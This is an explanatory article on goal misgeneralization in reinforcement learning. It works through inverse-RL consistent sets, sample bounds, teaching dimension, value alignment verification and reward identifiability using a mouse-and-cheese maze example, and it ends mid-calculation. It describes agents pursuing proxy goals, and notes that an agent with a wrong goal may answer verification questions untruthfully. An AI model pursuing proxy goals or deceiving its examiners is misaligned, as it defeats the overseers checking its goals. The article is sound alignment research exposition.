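# Environment diversity and randomization as provable remedies for goal ambiguity

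## How training can leave the goal open

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by letting it act, scoring the results with numbers called rewards, and adjusting the agent so that it collects more reward. Goal ambiguity arises when the behaviour that collects the most reward in training fits several goals equally well. An observer cannot tell which of these goals the agent pursues until it faces a new situation in which they require different actions.

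If the agent then pursues the wrong goal skilfully, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, including a game-playing agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers write down is an imperfect stand-in for the one they intend. In goal misgeneralization, the written goal can be correct, but training never, or hardly ever, includes situations in which pursuing a wrong goal would reduce the agent's reward.

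An obvious remedy is to vary the training until the goals lead to different behavior and pursuing the wrong ones earns less reward. Whether this works and how much variety it takes are partly mathematical questions.

### The mouse and the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner.

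The maze's *state* at each moment consists of the positions of the mouse, the walls and the cheese. The mouse takes an *action*, such as stepping left or staying put, and the *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. These are all 0 or 1 in this maze, but they would not be if the floor were slippery. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor make up an *environment*. A *level* is one specific maze layout with the cheese in one specific place, and each level is an environment by itself.

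None of this includes a goal, so the goal is represented formally by a *reward function*, which assigns a number to states, actions or transitions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the mouse's action in every state. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, averaged over any randomness. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible return. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the mouse earns 1 for every step that ends on the cheese. Its return is about 6.6 if it reaches the cheese on its fifth move and stays there, and about 4.8 if it does so on its eighth, so discounting makes the shorter route better.

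The *intended goal* is a reward function that gives 1 for every step that ends on the cheese, and a *proxy goal* gives 1 for every step that ends in the top-left corner. In a level with the cheese in that corner, both give the same reward for every route, so the mouse's behaviour there can't distinguish between them. In a level with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that settles in the corner gets no reward under the intended goal. Such a level is a *distinguishing level*, where behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal can be suboptimal for the intended goal.

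### The consistent set

An observer who sees the mouse walk to the cheese in the corner may want to know what it is after. Inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and identifies their large number as a key difficulty. All the reward functions under which the behaviour so far is optimal form the *consistent set*.

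The set has a simple shape. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward function $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $R$ is a list with one reward per state, $P_\pi$ is the table of next-state probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The return $V$ from each state satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The inequality therefore requires that the agent could not do better in any state by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy. Once the environment and the policy are known, everything that multiplies $R$ is known, so each inequality keeps only the reward functions on one side of a flat surface.

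A second environment adds its own inequalities. If the agent has the same goal in both environments, its reward function must satisfy all the inequalities, so the new consistent set is the intersection of the two separate ones. Adding environments can therefore shrink the consistent set or leave it unchanged, but can't restore excluded goals.

In a numerical version of the mouse example, the mouse earns $w_1$ for each step that ends on the cheese, $w_2$ for each step that ends in the corner, both if the cheese is in the corner, and nothing elsewhere. $\gamma$ stays at 0.9, and we assume the mouse in fact cares only about cheese.

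- In a maze with the cheese in the corner, the mouse goes there and stays. The observer learns that $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$, which keeps half of all possible pairs, including "only cheese" (1, 0) and "only corner" (0, 1).
- In a corridor with the cheese one step to the left and the corner one step to the right, the mouse goes left and stays. This adds $w_1 \ge w_2$ and leaves a quarter of the pairs. "Only corner" is gone.
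- With the cheese three steps to the left and the corner still one step to the right, the mouse again goes left. It waits two extra steps for the cheese, so $w_2$ is at most $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times $w_1$.

All three mazes leave open the possibility that the mouse likes the corner half as much as the cheese, (1, 0.5). Excluding this possibility takes a corridor with the cheese at least eight steps away, since $0.9^7$ is about 0.48. Excluding a mild dislike of the corner takes a different kind of maze, such as one where the short route to the cheese runs through the corner and a slightly longer route avoids it. Once the observer has seen the third maze, the second adds no information.

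Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of the step from the first maze to the second, for rewards that are weighted sums of features such as "on the cheese" and "in the corner". The theorem compares pairs of routes by the difference in how much of each feature they collect. If a second environment contains differences that no combination of the first environment's differences can reproduce, then some wrong reward fits everything that anyone could learn in the first environment but fails when the second is added. In the first maze, the cheese is in the corner, so every route collects equal amounts of both features. Moving a weight of 1 from cheese to corner therefore turns "only cheese" into "only corner" without changing how any two routes compare. The theorem covers unlimited feedback, including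 rankings of arbitrary pairs of routes, so more data from the same maze would not help.

The same paper includes two small gridworlds in which one consistent set lies strictly inside the other. Someone who starts with the more informative grid learns nothing more from the other, but taking them in the reverse order adds a good deal. The number of environments alone is therefore a poor measure of variety.

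### What more environments can and cannot remove

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity that remains in a consistent set into two kinds, and only one of them responds to new environments.

*Representational ambiguity* arises because the same goal can be written as different reward functions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units, as from dollars to cents, but doesn't change any decision. Adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't either. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, for example, an extra 1 per step raises the return of every policy by exactly 10. Subtracting the lowest reward and then dividing by the range removes this freedom, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh show that two reward functions on states produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when they are identical after this rescaling.

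They count the constant reward function here too, although it is an odder case. If an agent earns the same reward everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. The constant function therefore stays in the consistent set after any number of environments. Their definition of success requires a method to identify an agent's reward only when that reward is not constant, and accepts any answer otherwise.

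*Experimental ambiguity* is the kind that matters for the mouse. It arises when some environment would distinguish two goals, but the observer has not used it. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid of rooms always takes the shortest path to a location x. In the first maze, this could mean that only x is rewarding, or that a second location, y, is also rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y does attract the agent, and a further maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent stays where it arrives, this preference also implies that the reward at y is at least $\gamma^7$ times the reward at x.

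*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) later narrowed the representational part of the ambiguity by letting each task add a known reward to the unknown one. Known rewards fix the units, as a food pellet of known value would for the mouse, leaving undetermined only a constant added to every state. Amin, Jiang and Singh call this remaining ambiguity "merely representational", which seems right for rewards on states. Rewards on transitions also allow potential shaping, which alters more than the units and a constant but leaves optimal behaviour intact.

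Experimental ambiguity is not always worth removing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. A mouse that will only ever live in mazes with the cheese in the corner can keep either goal. Amin and colleagues similarly observe that an agent in one unchanging environment never learns the human's reward, but can do well forever by copying the first demonstration. The ambiguity starts to matter when the environment changes.

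### From watching an agent to training one

So far, the agent has had a goal that an observer didn't know. In training, the designer knows the intended reward but not what the trained network will pursue. Langosco and colleagues, citing Amin and Singh, note that features that occur together with reward in training can leave the trained agent's goal as ambiguous as a single environment leaves an observer's inference.

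We can apply the same mathematics to training by treating the behaviour it rewards as though it were a demonstration. The consistent set then contains the goals an agent could have while behaving perfectly in training. If training in enough environments narrows this set to the intended goal, up to representation, a perfectly trained agent cannot have a wrong goal. This argument depends on two substantial assumptions.

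One assumption is that the agent behaves optimally for its goal. The inequalities above require exact optimality, whereas real training stops at policies that are merely good. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses roughly a thousandth of its return, and training may never correct so small a loss. The mouse may then still have the proxy goal of reaching the corner, even though that goal is outside the consistent set.

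The ambiguity is worse for an observer who drops the assumption of optimality altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown. An agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes the negative of that reward, in every environment. The observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone what the agent's goal is and how it pursues that goal, and they show that preferring simple explanations does not resolve this. The observer has to assume something about how the agent plans.

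The other assumption is that a reward function can express the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions. Preferences over histories must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility: any two prospects can be compared; if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C; mixing the same alternative into two prospects does not change their order; and if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A fifth axiom requires that adding the same experience before two futures scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. If all five hold, a reward that depends only on the latest experience can express the preferences, and it is unique up to a positive scale factor.

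Some easily stated goals cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No such reward can make the four one-direction policies better than all others. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately, meaning that some reward function picks out exactly the right behaviour in each, while no single reward function does so in all of them. This is a problem for any remedy based on variety, because adding environments takes the learner further from an answer for such a task.

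In simple mazes, trained networks fit the picture of an agent with a reward fairly well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some on one such object and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Although nothing in training fixed these choices, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing.

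The set of goals consistent with training does not determine which goal an agent ends up with. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts the general point, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made in 1980. Agreement with the training examples cannot select among generalizations that all agree with them, so something else must, and Mitchell called that something bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly limit their theorems to whether misgeneralization is possible, and do not address how likely a given network is to misgeneralize. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler to detect or that yield reward more often, but this tendency is hard to turn into a prediction. One of their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, following colour rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to outweigh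 colour.

Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and that when the two training objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. If training only intersected the sets of goals consistent with each stage, the order would not matter.

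## Counting the distinguishing cases in a finite set of goals

The number of levels needed to shrink the consistent set to the intended goal alone is easiest to count when the designer can list every goal the agent might have. Suppose the list has $N$ goals, including the intended one, and that a single distinguishing level is enough to rule out a wrong goal. The second assumption is optimistic, since real training may not correct a fault that rarely reduces the agent's reward.

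### Levels drawn at random

Suppose that for each wrong goal, at least a fraction $p$ of all levels are distinguishing levels. A random level then fails to expose a given wrong goal with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent levels all fail with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-pm}$. There are $N-1$ wrong goals, and the chance that at least one survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

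$$\Pr(\text{some wrong goal survives}) \le (N-1)(1-p)^m \le N e^{-pm}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ once $m \ge \ln(N/\delta)/p$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the bound for rules that predict labels from examples. The same argument works with goals in place of rules and levels in place of examples.

With 1,024 goals, a $p$ of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, $\ln(N/\delta)$ is about 9.93, so 993 levels are enough. The number of goals matters little, since ruling out a single wrong goal would take about 300 levels and each doubling of the number of goals adds only about 69. The rarity of distinguishing levels matters much more, since halving $p$ doubles the number of levels needed.

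The bound overestimates the number of levels needed when the same levels rule out many wrong goals at once. If all 1,023 wrong goals shared the same 1% of distinguishing levels, about 300 levels would rule out all of them. The bound is nearly exact when the distinguishing levels don't overlap. For 100 wrong goals, each with its own 1% of levels, the formula gives 761 levels, and about 750 are needed.

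If $p$ is 0 for some wrong goal, $(1-p)^m$ equals 1 for every $m$, so the goal always stays in the consistent set. In the coin game, a million new layouts with the coin at the end would not have ruled out "go to the end". Adding goals to the list can also bring in wrong ones with a $p$ of 0. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. If the list consists of such pairings, some wrong ones may have a $p$ of 0 no matter how the designer draws the levels.

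A designer seldom knows $p$, but can use the number of training levels to bound it. After 993 levels, with 95% confidence, distinguishing levels make up less than 1% of the training distribution for any wrong goal still on the list. This doesn't limit failures under other distributions, where the same goal could fail half the time. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* extends the bound to training distributions that change between examples, with $p$ as the average over them, as long as the draws are independent.

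### Levels chosen one at a time

An examiner who chooses each level after seeing what the agent did on the previous one may need far fewer levels. Suppose each level has two possible outcomes, such as the mouse going to the cheese or not. Then $n$ levels can produce at most $2^n$ patterns of outcomes, and if $2^n$ is less than the number of goals $N$, at least two goals share a pattern. The examiner therefore needs at least $\log_2 N$ levels in the worst case, which is ten for 1,024 goals.

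Ten questions can identify one goal among 1,024 only if each question splits the remaining goals in half. For example, 1,024 possible mice might differ in how many extra steps, from 0 to 1,023, they will walk to reach cheese rather than the corner. A corridor with the cheese 512 steps farther away than the corner separates the upper half from the lower half. Each later corridor halves the remaining group, so only one mouse is left after the tenth.

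This works because the mice have a natural order, which goals usually lack. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) studies searches without such an order, in which the examiner always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. He proves that a constant times $\log N$ questions are enough under two conditions. First, there must be some mix of questions to which every candidate would answer yes about half the time. Second, it must be possible to get from any question to any other through small changes, each of which alters only a few candidates' answers.

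The corridors satisfy both. When the cheese is no farther away than the corner, every mouse goes to the cheese. When it is 1,024 steps farther, none does. Each added step changes exactly one mouse's choice, so the mice must split evenly at some distance in between. Nowak's formula gives at most 18 questions here. This bound is loose but has the right order of magnitude.

If each of the agent's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the examiner can repeat every question and take the majority answer. By Nowak's bound, 34 repetitions of each of the ten questions give 95% confidence. Nowak also analyses a method that reduces a candidate's weight after each answer that contradicts it, instead of discarding it, which brings the total number of questions back to a constant times $\log N$. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio,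 2021) applies Fano's inequality, a version of the counting argument for noisy data, to an observer who infers a reward from sampled trajectories. In the hard cases the paper constructs, the number of samples must grow at least like $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of states.

### When each question exposes one goal

Suppose the intended goal is cheese alone, and each of 1,023 wrong goals adds one other object, such as a thimble or a button, that the mouse would turn aside for. If a level has room for only one such object, seeing the mouse walk past a thimble rules out only the thimble goal. The examiner therefore needs 1,023 levels, one for each object, to establish that the mouse has none of the wrong goals. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, pictures this as a star with one hypothesis at the centre and the others at the ends of the spokes, where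 each question eliminates only one spoke.

The same thing happens in ordinary classification. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) considers points on a circle that a straight line divides into positive and negative. If the line cuts off one point or none, a learner may have to ask for every label. But most lines cut off many points, and the learner can then find a point on each side with a few random questions and locate the boundaries by binary search. It therefore needs only about $\log m$ questions on average for $m$ points, if the line is picked at random from all the possible ones. Choosing questions does little to help a learner confirm that a rare fault is absent, though it greatly helps in locating a common one.

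Dasgupta also gives classes in which even the average number of questions is at least $m/8$. But when all candidates are equally likely, always asking the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly takes, on average, at most $4 \ln N$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy. This guarantee holds for any list of candidates, but it is weak, since the factor is about 28 for 1,024 candidates.

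His later paper defines a measure, $\rho$, of when choosing questions helps. Among all pairs of candidates that disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, $\rho$ is the fraction that a good question is sure to break up, whatever the answer. Any strategy needs about $1/\rho$ questions for some candidates. For the corridors, $\rho$ is about a half. For a star, it can be as low as $\varepsilon$, which makes choosing questions hardly better than drawing them at random.

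A few unusual cases can change this. In one of Dasgupta's examples, adding a small proportion of a second kind of data point, on which the troublesome hypotheses split evenly, reduces the number of labels needed from about $1/\varepsilon$ to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But the learner must search through many unlabelled points to find the useful ones. A designer who builds levels can skip this search. If a single level can hold all 1,023 objects, and a mouse tempted by any of them would still turn aside there, then a mouse that goes straight to the cheese is tempted by none of them.

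Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010), in *The true sample complexity of active learning*, object that it is easy to read too much into such lower bounds, because in many of these problems active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially. This is less reassuring for ruling out goals, because an examiner who guesses "cheese alone" may be right from the start but still needs the 1,023 levels to know it.

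### When the designer already knows the goal

A designer who trains an agent knows the intended goal and only has to rule out the others on a finite list. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) measure how many cases this takes. For each goal, they consider the smallest set of cases, with their correct answers, that fits no other goal on the list. The *teaching dimension* is the size of the largest of these sets. The cases must work for any learner that chooses a goal fitting them, so the designer can't rely on the learner to prefer the right goal among several that fit.

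A teacher who knows the goal may need fewer than $\log_2 N$ cases to identify it. If the mouse should walk up to 300 extra steps for cheese, two corridors are enough. The mouse should go to the cheese in the one with 300 extra steps but not in the one with 301. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses a similar threshold to compare the three situations. The error falls roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ random examples and as $1/2^n$ with $n$ examples the learner chooses, while a teacher needs only two examples.

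Another example has ten lights and a mouse that should enter a room only if certain lights are on, so there are 1,024 possible rules. An examiner can find the rule with ten questions, turning off a different light each time. To teach a rule that requires three lights, four cases are enough. In one, only those three are on and the mouse should enter, so no other light can be required. In each of the other cases, a different one of the three is off and the mouse should stay out.

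For the temptations, knowing the goal doesn't reduce the number of levels needed, and the teaching dimension is still 1,023. Only one goal on that list is hard to teach, and it is the one the designer wants, cheese alone. The thimble goal, by contrast, can be taught with a single level where the mouse should turn aside for the thimble. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a list of $N$ goals has teaching dimension $N-1$, removing one goal brings it down to 1.

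The table compares the counts for these three lists, assuming that every corridor, light pattern or object is equally likely in the random draws.

| What the 1,024 goals differ in | Random levels (95% confidence) | Chosen levels, goal unknown | Chosen levels, goal known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps the mouse will walk for cheese | about 3,800 | 10 | 2 |
| Which of ten lights must be on (three are) | at most 159 | 10 | 4 |
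| Which object tempts the mouse (none does) | about 10,000 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Finding the smallest set of levels that exposes every wrong goal is a set-cover problem, in which each level covers the wrong goals it exposes. The problem is NP-hard in general, but repeatedly adding the level that exposes the most remaining wrong goals produces a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

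### Certifying a finished agent

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to an agent that has finished training, and compare the result to a driving test. The examiner knows the intended reward and checks whether the agent's behaviour is optimal for it, but does not need to learn the agent's own reward. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward and the intended one are weighted sums of the same $k$ known features.

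The consistent set of the intended behaviour includes constant rewards, which permit any behaviour, so the test must require more than that the agent's reward lie in this set. It requires the agent's weights $w'$ to make every action that is optimal for the intended reward strictly better than every action that is not, in each state. If the rows of a matrix $\Delta$ hold the feature differences between these actions, the condition is $\Delta w' > 0$. The examiner computes $\Delta$ once, drops the redundant rows, and can then test any number of agents.

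How many questions this takes depends on what the agent can report:

- its weights: one question;
- its reward in a chosen state: at most $k$ questions;
- the long-run value it assigns to states and actions: at most $k(d+1)$ questions, where $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow one action;
- which of two routes it prefers: in a small gridworld with a target, plain ground and water, two questions.

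All of these counts depend on the agent answering truthfully, which an agent with the wrong goal may have reason not to do. Watching the agent's actions avoids this problem, but Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of sampled actions can certify exact alignment without assuming that the agent acts optimally. For example, an agent that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks of that state.

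In their random gridworlds, the tests based on weights and route preferences made no errors, and the best test based on actions was nearly as accurate. In a driving simulator, they first had to infer the intended reward from preferences. With simulated preferences, the best tests were perfectly accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

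They also prove that two environments are enough to verify that an agent will lose at most $\varepsilon$ in any environment with the same states and intended reward. The number of designed environments needed to find an unknown reward, by contrast, grows logarithmically with the number of states. The proof of the verification result uses the fact that if two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state, the value of any policy changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so an agent that is optimal for one reward falls at most $\varepsilon$ short on the other. The count of two understates what verification requires, because the examiner must be free to construct the environments and sees the agent's entire policy in each, so one query returns an action for every state rather than a single yes or no.

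A planner can sometimes satisfy a user's goal without identifying it. *Goal Alignment* (2023) tests a planner that can ask the user which conditions belong to the goal. For many of the problems, the planner asked no questions because it found a plan guaranteed to satisfy the goal without them.

### Infinitely many goals

If the weights in a reward can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many goals and $\ln N$ is infinite. But the goals matter only through the patterns of answers they can produce on the levels drawn. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is the largest number $d$ of levels on which the goals can produce all $2^d$ patterns. On $m$ levels, a set of goals with VC dimension $d$ produces at most about $m^d$ patterns, so $d \ln m$ replaces $\ln N$, and the number of random levels needed is roughly $d/p$, up to logarithmic factors. For weighted sums of $k$ features and questions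 that compare two routes, $d$ is at most $k$.

The guarantee is also weaker, because goals arbitrarily close to the intended one can remain. If the mouse's limit can be any real number, a wrong limit remains only if no sampled corridor falls between it and the true one. About 370 random corridors are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every remaining limit gives the wrong behaviour in at most 1% of corridors. That is fewer than the 993 needed for an arbitrary list of 1,024 goals, even though infinitely many limits remain.

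Exact identification can take many levels even when the dimension is small. The temptation goals have dimension 1, since no mouse on the list turns aside for two different objects, but ruling them all out takes 1,023 levels. If the objects are equally common, each of these goals fails on only about 0.1% of levels, so a guarantee that applies only to goals failing on more than 1% of levels rules out none of them.

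## When two environments are enough to identify a reward

The counts in the previous section mostly assume that each level gives one of two possible results. An agent that acts partly at random reveals more, because the probability of each action shows how strongly the agent prefers it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments can be enough to identify such an agent's reward function, up to a constant added to every reward.

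They study an *entropy-regularized expert*. When this agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it earns a reward $R(s,a)$, and at every step it also earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures randomness. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The expert's best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

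$V(s)$ is the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$, including bonuses, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. With $\lambda = 1$, an action whose $Q$ is 1 higher than another's is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be chosen.

Economists derived the same model in a different way. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that an agent has these action probabilities if it always takes the best action after a certain kind of random shock changes each action's payoff. Kang traces the single-environment result, which comes next, to econometrics work from 2002.

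### What one environment leaves open

Suppose an observer knows the environment, $\lambda$ and the expert's policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. Cao and colleagues' first theorem shows that the policy contains no information about $V$. If the observer replaces $V$ with any function $v$ of the state, the formula produces a reward that explains the policy perfectly.

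To see why, start from the equation that defines the expert's value function:

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\lambda}\right).$$

If we substitute $v$ for $V$ and use the reward built from $v$, the exponent becomes $\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s)/\lambda$. The action probabilities sum to 1, so the right-hand side reduces to $v(s)$, and $v$ solves the equation. This solution is unique when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $v$ is the value function for this reward, and the formula for the best policy then gives $\pi$.

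The observer is therefore missing one number per state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One of the $n$ missing numbers is the harmless constant, and the others correspond to potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions.

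Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to $Q$, which combines immediate and future reward. An observer can infer from the policy how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of this comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state the action leads to.

### A mouse with two rooms

Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, one of which contains cheese. At each step it can stay or switch rooms. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the cheese room and 0 for each step it begins in the empty room, whichever action it takes. Let $\lambda = 1$.

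From either room, the mouse can stay or move to the other, so starting a step in the cheese room is worth exactly 1 more than starting it in the empty one. Choosing the cheese room, by moving or staying, is therefore worth $\gamma$ more than choosing the empty one. The mouse chooses the cheese room with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which is 62.2% when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 71.1% when it is 0.9.

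Consider a mouse that doesn't care about cheese but likes going through the door in one direction. It earns 1 for entering the cheese room, loses 1 for leaving it, and earns nothing for staying in either room. The empty room is worth exactly 1 more to this mouse than the cheese room, because from there it can still earn the reward for entering. Heading for the cheese room gains the mouse 1 immediately but forgoes $\gamma$ in later reward, for a net advantage of $1-\gamma$.

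| Reward | Stay with cheese | Leave cheese | Stay in empty room | Enter cheese room | Heads for cheese, $\gamma=0.5$ | Heads for cheese, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| Door | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 62.2% | 52.5% |

The two mice behave identically when the discount factor is 0.5, so no amount of watching would tell them apart. At 0.9, the first mouse is more attracted to the cheese room than before, and the second is almost indifferent.

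The second environment also excludes every other wrong reward. Up to an added constant, the rewards that fit the first environment are $1-c/2$ for staying with the cheese, $1-c$ for leaving it, 0 for staying in the empty room and $c/2$ for entering the cheese room, where $c$ can be any number. The cheese reward has $c=0$ and the door reward has $c=2$. In the second environment, with a discount factor of 0.9, heading for the cheese room has a value $0.9 - 0.4c$ higher than the alternative. The observed 71.1% corresponds to a difference of 0.9, so $c$ must be 0.

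A designer may not be able to change how an agent discounts the future, but ending the session at random has the same effect. If sessions end with probability 0.5 after each step, a mouse that does not discount at all behaves as if $\gamma$ were 0.5. Lowering the probability to 0.1 raises the effective $\gamma$ to 0.9.

Changing the transitions can also work. Suppose $\gamma$ stays at 0.5 but the door jams on half of all attempts, in both directions. The mouse that likes cheese now chooses the action that favours the cheese room 58% of the time. The mouse that likes the door chooses it 66% of the time, if its reward depends on trying the door rather than on getting through.

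### Two environments in general

Suppose the observer sees one expert in each of two environments, with transition probabilities $P^1$ and $P^2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Both experts have the same reward, so the two expressions for it must agree in every state and for every action:

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a\mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P^1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a\mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P^2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s').$$

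The only unknowns are the two value functions, and they enter linearly. This gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. As with any linear system, two solutions can differ only by a solution of the same equations with the known terms removed, which here means functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ for which

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P^1(s'\mid s,a)w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P^2(s'\mid s,a)w_2(s') \quad\text{for all } s, a.$$

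Constant functions always satisfy this. If $w_1$ is 1 everywhere, $w_2$ can be $(1-\gamma_1)/(1-\gamma_2)$ everywhere. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if at least one of the two functions is constant in every solution. They prove in their second theorem that if a reward explains both policies in such environments, it is identified up to a constant.

A common reward may not exist if the two experts have different goals. A problem with 18 states and 5 actions has 90 equations, of which at most 35 are independent. Two policies that come from a common reward must therefore satisfy at least 55 further conditions, so an observer will usually notice if the experts don't share a goal.

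Identifying a reward up to a constant is demanding, but it is necessary for predicting behaviour in arbitrary new environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) cites a proof that an inferred reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under every small change to some set of transition probabilities only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant.

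### A test for any pair of environments

The value-distinguishing condition refers to all possible functions on the states, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Let $P^i_a$ be the table of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

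$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each unknown value. Its rank is the number of linearly independent columns, and it can't be $2n$ because the constant functions always give a combination of the columns that equals zero. If the rank is $2n-1$, there is no other such combination apart from its multiples. If the rank is lower, the reward can change by more than a constant without affecting either policy.

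Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a geometric version of the same condition. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaffected form an $n$-dimensional subspace of reward space. Adding a second environment identifies the reward up to a constant if the two subspaces share only the constants, so that together they span $2n - 1$ dimensions.

For the mouse, with the actions "stay" and "switch" and the cheese room listed first, the matrix is

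$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.1\\ 1 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.9\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

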